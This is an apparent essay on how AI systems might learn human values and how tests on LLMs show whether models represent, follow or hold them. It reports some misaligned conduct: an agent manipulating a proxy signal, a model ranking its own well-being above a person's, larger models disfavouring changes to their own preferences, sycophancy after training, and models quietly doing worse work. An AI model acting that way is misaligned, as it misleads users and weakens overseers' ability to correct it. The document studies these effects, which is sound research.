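Even if a machine starts with its designers' concepts, it may later replace those concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches from classical to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology (its model of what the world contains) has changed and its goal may no longer be well defined.

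Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the agent will receive whatever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate, like the brother's cheerful messages.

His own method keeps the old utility function and builds a map from the new states to the old ones. The value of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to, weighted by their probabilities. A program searches for this map and another from the old states to the new. It tries to find maps that, when used to translate between the models, make their predictions about the effects of actions and about sensor readings match as closely as possible.

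He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the two middle places look the same. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this map:

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model |
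|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end has a utility of 1 and every other place 0, as most people would expect. But a goal about the ends is easy to translate because the agent can see them. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four old places, the same map would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the new third about 0.5. An agent that couldn't reach the new fourth place would then treat the new third as about half as good, though its designers might think that place worth nothing.

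Something similar could happen to the value Ana places on sleep. Suppose an AGI discovers that a night's sleep consists of two separate processes, one that removes tiredness and one that sorts memories, and that the pill replaces only the first. Ana has never had to decide which she values, because she has always had both. The assistant could use a map that matches predictions to learn how the two processes relate to what she calls sleep, but not how much each matters to her. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it becomes impractical to compute when there are many.

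### Whether different minds find the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if different learners tended to settle on the same concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do, because some high-level concepts are useful to almost any mind that has to predict the same world. Wentworth's example is "tree". An observer who examines one tree learns a good deal about others, so even an alien would have reason to recognise the pattern.

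Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a translation between two agents' concepts is guaranteed to exist. The agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latent variables. A variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions, redundancy and mediation. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the variable. Mediation means that, given the variable, one part provides no further information about the other.

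The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. Someone can estimate it precisely from either of two well-separated portions of the gas. Once she knows the temperature, the exact state of the molecules in one portion gives her almost no further information about the molecules in the other.

If the first agent's variable is a natural latent, the second agent can calculate it from its own variables, as long as these explain everything that connects the two parts. Both parts contain the information needed to work out the temperature, so any full explanation of what they have in common must include that information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. The second agent might use a complete description of one part as its latent variable, and the first agent's concept would then have to be recoverable from that part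 alone.

The result also holds approximately. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first. The average uncertainty that remains is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

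This could help de Blanc's agent. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about separate portions of the gas and explains what connects them, the agent can recover the temperature from that model even if the model doesn't contain atoms.

It is much less clear that loneliness meets the conditions. The brother's messages and his spending on evenings out may both be signs of it, but neither is enough to establish it. Long hours at work could also reduce both, so someone who already knew whether he was lonely could still learn something about one from the other. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist, and their examples concern gases, coins, dice and a type of random process. They also point out that even when a translation exists, the agents have to find out which words refer to which variables.

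Some evidence suggests that concepts converge. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide up the world in much the way the words do. They also cite research that found apparently human concepts inside neural networks, and research that successfully merged parts of different networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

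*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says it is unclear how far this hypothesis holds, though most results suggest that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge. It lists possible reasons, including that training favours simple representations and that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. But two networks could share representations that differ from people's concepts.

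*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) provides some evidence of such a difference. The researchers gave reasoning models visual puzzles grouped by human concepts such as order, counting, and same or different. Inside the models, the puzzles clustered by the operation they required, which is a sensible grouping but often not the researchers' own. For example, puzzles that involved moving an object often clustered together even if they had very different rules and belonged to different concepts. People might also group some of these puzzles by movement, so this is only modest evidence against convergence.

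The concepts a learner needs may depend on its task. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) argues that an abstraction is good or bad only relative to the questions someone asks of it. Physicists can ignore the atoms in a frictionless surface because they aren't asking about them. Similarly, the program that picks Ana's videos may not need to distinguish loneliness from boredom if both keep people watching, but a system that advised people about their families would need to.

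### How LLMs separate kinds of value

LLMs have an advantage here because they learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of what people value. They might still draw the boundaries between values differently from people. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether LLMs keep moral value separate from grammatical and economic value. They later revised the study to include newer models.

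The researchers began with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very good to very bad, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or selling counterfeit cancer medicine. For the grammar test, they wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of errors. For the economic test, they added an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, the nurse in the kidney sentence wears a $25 Casio watch in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. Each test therefore had 68 sentences in which moral value varied independently of grammar or price.

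Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set from −10 to +10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so people distinguished moral from grammatical value. The models rated the sentences on similar scales. The table shows how closely some of their ratings matched what they were supposed to measure, and how closely they matched human moral ratings.

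| Model | Grammar ratings: match with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: match with human moral ratings | Economic ratings: match with retail price | Economic ratings: match with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
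| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

All five models' moral ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.97 or higher, but moral value also influenced the models' other ratings. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

One possible explanation is that models give low ratings to any unusual text, whether it is immoral or ungrammatical. Cho and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B with sentences that were equally predictable at each level of grammar, and its moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40. Larger models did no better than smaller ones overall. Training on human feedback was not needed to produce the effect, since models without it had similar patterns in their internal activity. Cho and colleagues suspect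 that the effect comes from the many meanings of words like "good" in ordinary text.

They also looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished good actions from bad ones. When they reversed the activity along this direction in Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between its economic ratings and retail prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. This suggests that moral information was causing some of the errors. But 0.55 comes from the layer of the network where the change worked best, so it probably overstates how reliably the method helps.

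The grammar result is more convincing than the economic one, because Cho and colleagues compared economic ratings with shop prices without asking people to make the same judgement. A person asked for the economic value of a sentence about a kidney donation might also think of the kidney rather than the nurse's watch. Large closed models did not mix up the values in their ratings, though some smaller ones did. The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026. It still shows that a model can match people's moral judgements almost exactly and yet let those judgements affect unrelated ones. An assistant with this fault might rate Ana's sleep as better on nights when she had done something kind.

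### What a good grasp of human values proves

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic. They had long warned that human values would be hard to specify. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish-granting device throws her out of it. Soares used the example of *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

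Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean instead of what they literally say, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Developers could therefore soon ask such a model how good an outcome is, and use its answers as a value function about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgement. He claimed that MIRI had expected two difficulties, writing down the right function and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first had turned out easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

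Researchers at MIRI replied that the main difficulty had always been making an AI care about human values. Barnett quotes Soares recalling people's argument that an AI could of course learn about value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky told Barnett that the complexity of wishes matters because developers have to get something complicated into a machine's preferences. Getting it into the machine's predictions is necessary but not sufficient.

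The two sides are partly talking about different relations between a machine and a value. Barnett's 2023 argument is about representing values, provided that people can extract the machine's judgements and use them. MIRI's reply is about being guided by values and holding them, including in situations nobody planned for. Neither side is discussing the fourth relation, having something at stake, because Soares doesn't use "care" in that sense. A year later, Barnett restated his main point as the claim that LLMs usually carry out instructions as users intend, which is about being guided by values, at least in ordinary tasks.

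Barnett is right that this is real progress. An LLM can give sensible advice about a lonely brother without anyone having to write a definition of loneliness. The old warnings about literal-minded machines also don't describe current LLMs well. In the discussion of his post, one critic objected that a short program could phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody would think this solved part of the alignment problem. Another commenter answered that an LLM can be part of the system, with access to all of its reasoning, whereas a stranger would lack the context. This makes an LLM a much more useful adviser than a stranger, but the system still has to act on the advice.

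The pointers problem also limits how useful an LLM's judgements can be. An LLM that scores outcomes from written descriptions can't take account of what a description leaves out, just as people can't object to a genocide that the pictures don't show. If Ana's assistant reports that her brother has sent a cheerful message every night, an LLM will probably approve, but it would need to know who wrote the messages to judge the outcome correctly.

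Searching hard for the highest score makes such gaps more dangerous. Suppose an assistant considers 1,000 plans, and an LLM approves 500 of them. Ana would approve 490 of those, but the other 10 are harmful plans with misleadingly attractive descriptions. If the LLM was right to reject the 500 it didn't approve, it judged 99 per cent of the plans correctly. An assistant that picks an approved plan at random will choose a harmful one 2 per cent of the time. But if the harmful plans have the highest scores, an assistant that always picks the highest-scoring plan will choose a harmful one every time.

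How accurate the specification must be therefore depends partly on how the machine uses it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that powerful systems, or systems in unfamiliar situations, will act on alien drives with catastrophic results. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes this concern seriously but finds it less worrying, especially for systems of intermediate ability. It argues that developers don't need to give AI long-term goals that would be safe to pursue to the extreme. An assistant that suggests a few ways to help Ana's brother, and asks her before it acts, can work with a less precise idea of loneliness than one that rearranges his life to minimise it.

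## Testing whether a machine has taken values up

An assistant that asks Ana before it acts gives her a chance to catch its mistakes, but she can't check everything an AGI does for her. She would want evidence beforehand that it had taken up her values. Researchers have looked for such evidence in LLMs by giving them questionnaires, making them choose between outcomes, and retraining them to see what changes. The weaker tests can show at most that a model represents a value, which is one of the four relations a machine might have to it. Stronger tests give evidence about whether the value guides the model's behaviour, or whether the model holds it.

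### Giving models a survey

The simplest test is to ask a model the questions that sociologists ask people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 106 LLMs. They gave each model 150,000 queries covering 625 scenarios and converted the answers into scores for the ten values in Schwartz's theory. They also scored the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey on the same scales, to compare them with the models.

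The researchers repeated the questions because a single answer from an LLM may not be typical. In a separate check, they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji went with a tweet, repeating each question five times. Even with the models' randomness turned down, more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers.

The models' scores lay close together and mostly outside the range of human groups. Distance between groups was measured by combining differences in average scores and in spread. The two least similar national groups were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the most similar country. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs have internal value systems, and that current training has concentrated those values in a narrow, idealised region.

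The comparison of spread is misleading because it sets repeated answers from one model against answers from many different people. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of any national group. But if someone asked Ana the same questions thousands of times, her answers would also vary less than those of a whole country.

The difference in average scores is more informative and accounts for about 92 per cent of the squared distance between models and people. It suggests that the models don't simply reproduce the average person's opinions. However, a model could get such scores by giving answers its developers would find admirable, even if those answers are unrelated to how it acts. The survey also doesn't show that a model represents Ana's values, because nobody asked the model to predict her answers. The simulations by Park and colleagues, which predicted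 individual people's survey answers, are better evidence of that. The models that Zhang and colleagues name range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have since replaced them.

### Choosing between outcomes

Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every value highly, but a choice between two outcomes requires a ranking. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 LLMs which of two states of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and some AI systems gaining citizenship in Japan. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

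To turn these choices into utilities, they assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ, and that its utility varies from one occasion to the next with variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 0 and the fall in poverty has 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root is then 1, and the model should pick the fall in poverty about 84 per cent of the time, because Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. A program searches for the numbers that best fit the observed choices, and the researchers test them on choices the program hasn't seen. Many circular choices would make the fit poor.

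The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. The largest models made circular choices among three outcomes less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a model choosing at random, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns are circular. They also came closer than smaller models to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

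Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in LLMs "in a meaningful sense". But a model without values of its own could also make consistent choices, such as ranking a fall in poverty above an asteroid impact, just by predicting which outcomes people consider better. The researchers also told an LLM that it was a particular politician and asked for its preferences. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump. Since one model can produce such different rankings, a utility function that fits its answers may describe a role it is playing.

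The results that alarmed the most people were the exchange rates between lives from different groups. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each group. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly.

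Rates of this kind magnify small differences in utility. Suppose a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If b were 1.15 higher instead, the rate would fall to about three to one. If a were also 0.5 for both countries, the rate would return to ten to one. A low a means that the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's preferences. So a rate of ten to one could come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weaker preference combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives. Either would be a serious fault in a system that allocated medicine, but developers would have to correct them differently.

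All the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

### When the order of the options changes the answer

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their rankings depended on superficial details by translating the questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, adding typing errors and relabelling the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Other work has found less stability. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) cites research by Khan and colleagues that documented cultural inconsistencies in LLMs' answers to different prompts.

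The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference when forced to choose. They therefore average the answers over both orders, so a model that always picks "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. This makes the utilities fit the choices better.

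In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested each order separately. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven kinds of violation, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. Testing each level in both orders produced 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't have to ask each question repeatedly.

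In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the more probable choice in every pair. This is far more often than chance would produce, because seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns of choices (0.24 per cent) form a ranking. But the models rarely followed a ranking firmly. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 0.9 for every choice, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

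The rankings also depended heavily on which story came first. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, reversing the order changed the ranking or the choices that contradicted it. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but as the second least serious after the reversal. If stories about one principle always came before stories about another, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and then the opposite ranking when the order was reversed. A consistent ranking in a single order is therefore weak evidence that the model is weighing the principles.

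Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues combined all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people's rankings are similar. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the model's separate sets. Suppose, for example, that a model picks physical harm as worse than disloyalty with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.6, which looks like a mild but steady preference. But a user sees only one order, and in the second the model will usually pick disloyalty as worse.

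Averaging is still a sensible way to estimate a model's overall leaning, which is what Mazeika and colleagues wanted, but a poor way to find out whether the model would apply that leaning in a particular case. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without letting them reason before they answered, so they might be more consistent when allowed to reason.

### Finding the value behind someone's choices

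Ana's assistant needs to recognise her values, however it ranks values itself. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model learns why someone chooses, or only a surface feature that accompanies the choice. In one case, an imaginary user prefers a legal tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over a tool that corrects past errors and never adapts. The user's reason could be the value (avoiding harm) or the feature (adapting). After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the researchers swap the features, so that the tool that avoids harm now never adapts. The model then has to predict which tool the user would pick.

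In the benchmark, each model answers 12,000 questions covering 11 values. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value 30 per cent of the time on average, and each scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models explicitly to follow the value raised the average to 33 per cent. Letting them reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Developers have since replaced all nine models, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

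The low scores look worse than they are, as a small version of the test shows. Ana compares five pairs of assistants. Each time, she chooses a formal assistant that is honest about how tired she will be over an informal one that spares her feelings. A model must then predict whether she would choose an honest, informal assistant or a tactful, formal one.

Suppose the model initially assigns a 30 per cent probability to her caring about honesty and 70 per cent to her just liking formal writing. Both explanations predict all five choices equally well, so the choices shouldn't change those probabilities. Forty choices of the same kind shouldn't either. This probably explains why Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost identical scores with 5, 20 and 40 examples. Their benchmark measures which explanation a model picks when the evidence fits both, and they acknowledge that predicting the value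 isn't always the reasonable answer.

Now add a sixth choice, in which Ana picks an honest, informal assistant over a tactful, formal one. If people follow their real reason nine times out of ten, the probability that she cares about honesty rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

A second choice like this raises it to about 0.97. A model that learns from evidence should now predict that she will choose honesty, and one that keeps predicting formal writing has missed the reason for her choices. Developers would also need to ask many questions. On a test of only 20, a model that guessed would follow the value 30 per cent of the time or less in about 6 per cent of attempts, so a score that low could be bad luck.

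A good score on the extended test would be evidence that the model represents what Ana values, but not that her values guide what it does.

### Comparing what models say with what they choose

Researchers can test whether a value guides a model by asking the model for its principles and then giving it decisions to make. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete cases. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then described a case in which the model controls a car that could swerve away from five pedestrians and hit someone else. They compared how often the model endorsed a principle with how often its concrete choices followed it. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both.

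Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. In one version of the driving case, the car would hit two people instead of one, and someone who accepts one death to save five may reasonably hesitate to accept two. In another pair, the general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while in the concrete case the model plays a particular person and says which of two partners it would like. A model can give one answer about people in general and a different one for the character it is playing without contradicting itself.

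Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave models four kinds of simplified medical diagnosis tasks and asked separately for the probability that a patient has the disease and for a choice to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

Together, the probability and the decision show how the model weighs different mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. For a patient with a 20 per cent chance of the disease, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing it, 0.2 × 10 = 2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If the penalty for a missed disease were only 2, ruling it out would have an expected penalty of 0.4 and be the best decision. Yamin and colleagues searched for the penalties that best explained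 each model's decisions, and compared them with the penalties the model reported when they asked. The table shows how many of the model's decisions were the best ones under each set of penalties. For the last column, the decision prompt also included the model's own probability estimate.

| Model | Costs it reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its estimate in the prompt |
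|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case, which makes their decisions easy to match. Even so, the models' stated priorities were a poor guide to their decisions. GPT-5's reported costs matched its decisions considerably better with more reasoning, but they still failed to explain about four in ten.

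Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use, an instruction that comes close to changing only the value. The models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Their trade-off between different costs moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. If Ana told an assistant with this fault that she now minded late nights less, it might become stricter about them. These models are no longer current either, and the tasks were all medical.

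### Training a value into a model

Developers can also try to change a model's values by training it. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied what else this training changes. They took four existing collections of paired answers, in which a person or an LLM had marked the better answer in each pair. Another LLM listed the values each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy and privacy, the researchers selected pairs in which only one answer expressed the value, and trained a model to prefer that answer. They used eight small models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families.

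The training made the models express the chosen value more often when they wrote about political issues. It also led them to express related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on any of the 15 values made their language more human-like and made them more validating and sycophantic. An assistant trained for empathy might therefore be kinder about Ana's tiredness and also quicker to agree that she deserves one more video.

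It is less clear that the models acquired the values themselves. The researchers used the same method to label the training data and to score the trained models' answers, so a model could do well by learning phrases that the labelling LLM labels as honest, even if its answers were false. Human reviewers found the intended value in 99 per cent of the answers labelled as violent, but in only 38 per cent of those labelled as empathetic, perhaps because people expect empathy from chatbots and don't notice it.

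How the researchers built the training data could also have caused some of the side effects. They reversed the rating whenever the original rater had preferred the answer without the value. For honesty, they reversed 17,197 of the 31,483 pairs, or about 55 per cent, so the training also taught the model to prefer many answers that raters had considered worse. To separate the effect of the value from that of the reversals, one would compare each model with another trained on equally many reversed pairs unrelated to honesty.

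Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's whole ranking of outcomes. For each question, an LLM played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match their votes. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But when it answered open questions, the share of answers that named its highest-ranked option fell from 36.6 to 30 per cent. Training had changed what the model picked when it had to answer "A" or "B", but those choices were still a weak guide to what it would say freely. Real people might also have voted differently from the simulated citizens.

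A machine that resisted such training would be a problem for value learning, because the machine has to change when Ana does. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues find this concerning, but they say it doesn't show that present models actively resist having their values changed.

### Offering models what they prefer

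If a model holds a value, the value should affect what the model does in tasks that don't mention preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the choices between outcomes, using policies and numbers of lives saved across different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, so the models' choices were very consistent.

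The researchers then had each model write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome the model had been offered for each.

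If the rankings motivated the models, the models should have written better for the outcomes they ranked higher. Across 8,400 comparisons, the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50 per cent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. The table gives the results of four comparisons, ignoring ties.

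| First version of the prompt | Second version | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome if the entry wins | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | No encouragement | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome if the entry wins | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

These checks make it hard to attribute the result to the judges or the tasks. The result is a serious problem for anyone who infers goals from choices alone, but it doesn't show that the models lack values. A surgeon may hope more for one patient's recovery than another's and still operate on both with the same care. Likewise, an LLM trained to do good work for everyone could prefer one outcome to another and still write equally well for either, which is what people would want for most tasks.

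The comparison with harmful outcomes is more encouraging evidence that something like a value can guide a model's work. The models wrote worse when winning would have funded something harmful, even though they were still prompted to write a winning entry. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before they compared the pieces. But they picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the comparison prompt mentioned no sponsor. A comparison with a harmless sponsor would show more clearly whether the harm made the difference. A separate worry is that users may not realise when a model does worse work for this reason.

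How much a model's preferences affect its behavior may depend on the task. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate is much more like choosing between outcomes than writing an essay is. An assistant that valued the lives of some nationalities above others might therefore translate equally well for everyone and still give biased advice about charities. None of the seven models Zhou and Ackerman tested was among the strongest of late 2026.

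### A checklist for test results

The table describes what would count as a convincing result for each of the four relations, and which results might be mistaken for one.

| Relation to the value | What a passing result would look like | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Represents it | The model predicts a particular person's unseen judgements better than someone who always gives the most common answer, including when her value and a surface feature point to different choices | Admirable answers to a survey; correct predictions when the surface feature alone would be enough |
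| Is guided by it | When only the value changes, the model's decisions change in the right direction and by about the right amount | A stated principle; language that sounds honest or kind; costs that researchers fitted to the same decisions |
| Holds it | The model acts on the value in different kinds of task, without a reminder, whatever the wording and order, and when nothing suggests a test | A ranking that appears only after averaging; a consistent role; obedience to an instruction that names the value |
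| Cares about it | No result from these tests would be enough, because people disagree about what counts as a stake | A model's statements about itself; a choice that puts its own well-being first |

A failed test can mislead as well. The model may have had too little evidence to identify the value, as in the Deep Value Benchmark, or it may have good reason to work just as carefully whatever the prize. Researchers should check that a model could have passed, as Zhou and Ackerman did by encouraging their models to write better.

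For Ana's assistant, developers could prepare 200 requests that affect her sleep without mentioning it, such as booking a flight, accepting an invitation or answering a late message. They would run each request twice, first with notes that Ana teaches at eight and hates being tired in class, then with notes that she has given up teaching and no longer minds late nights. An assistant guided by her values should protect her evenings much more often in the first version. As a control, the developers could change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of her phone, and check that the assistant's decisions stay the same. They could then repeat the test with the notes in a different order, and again months later with kinds of task that nobody had planned for.
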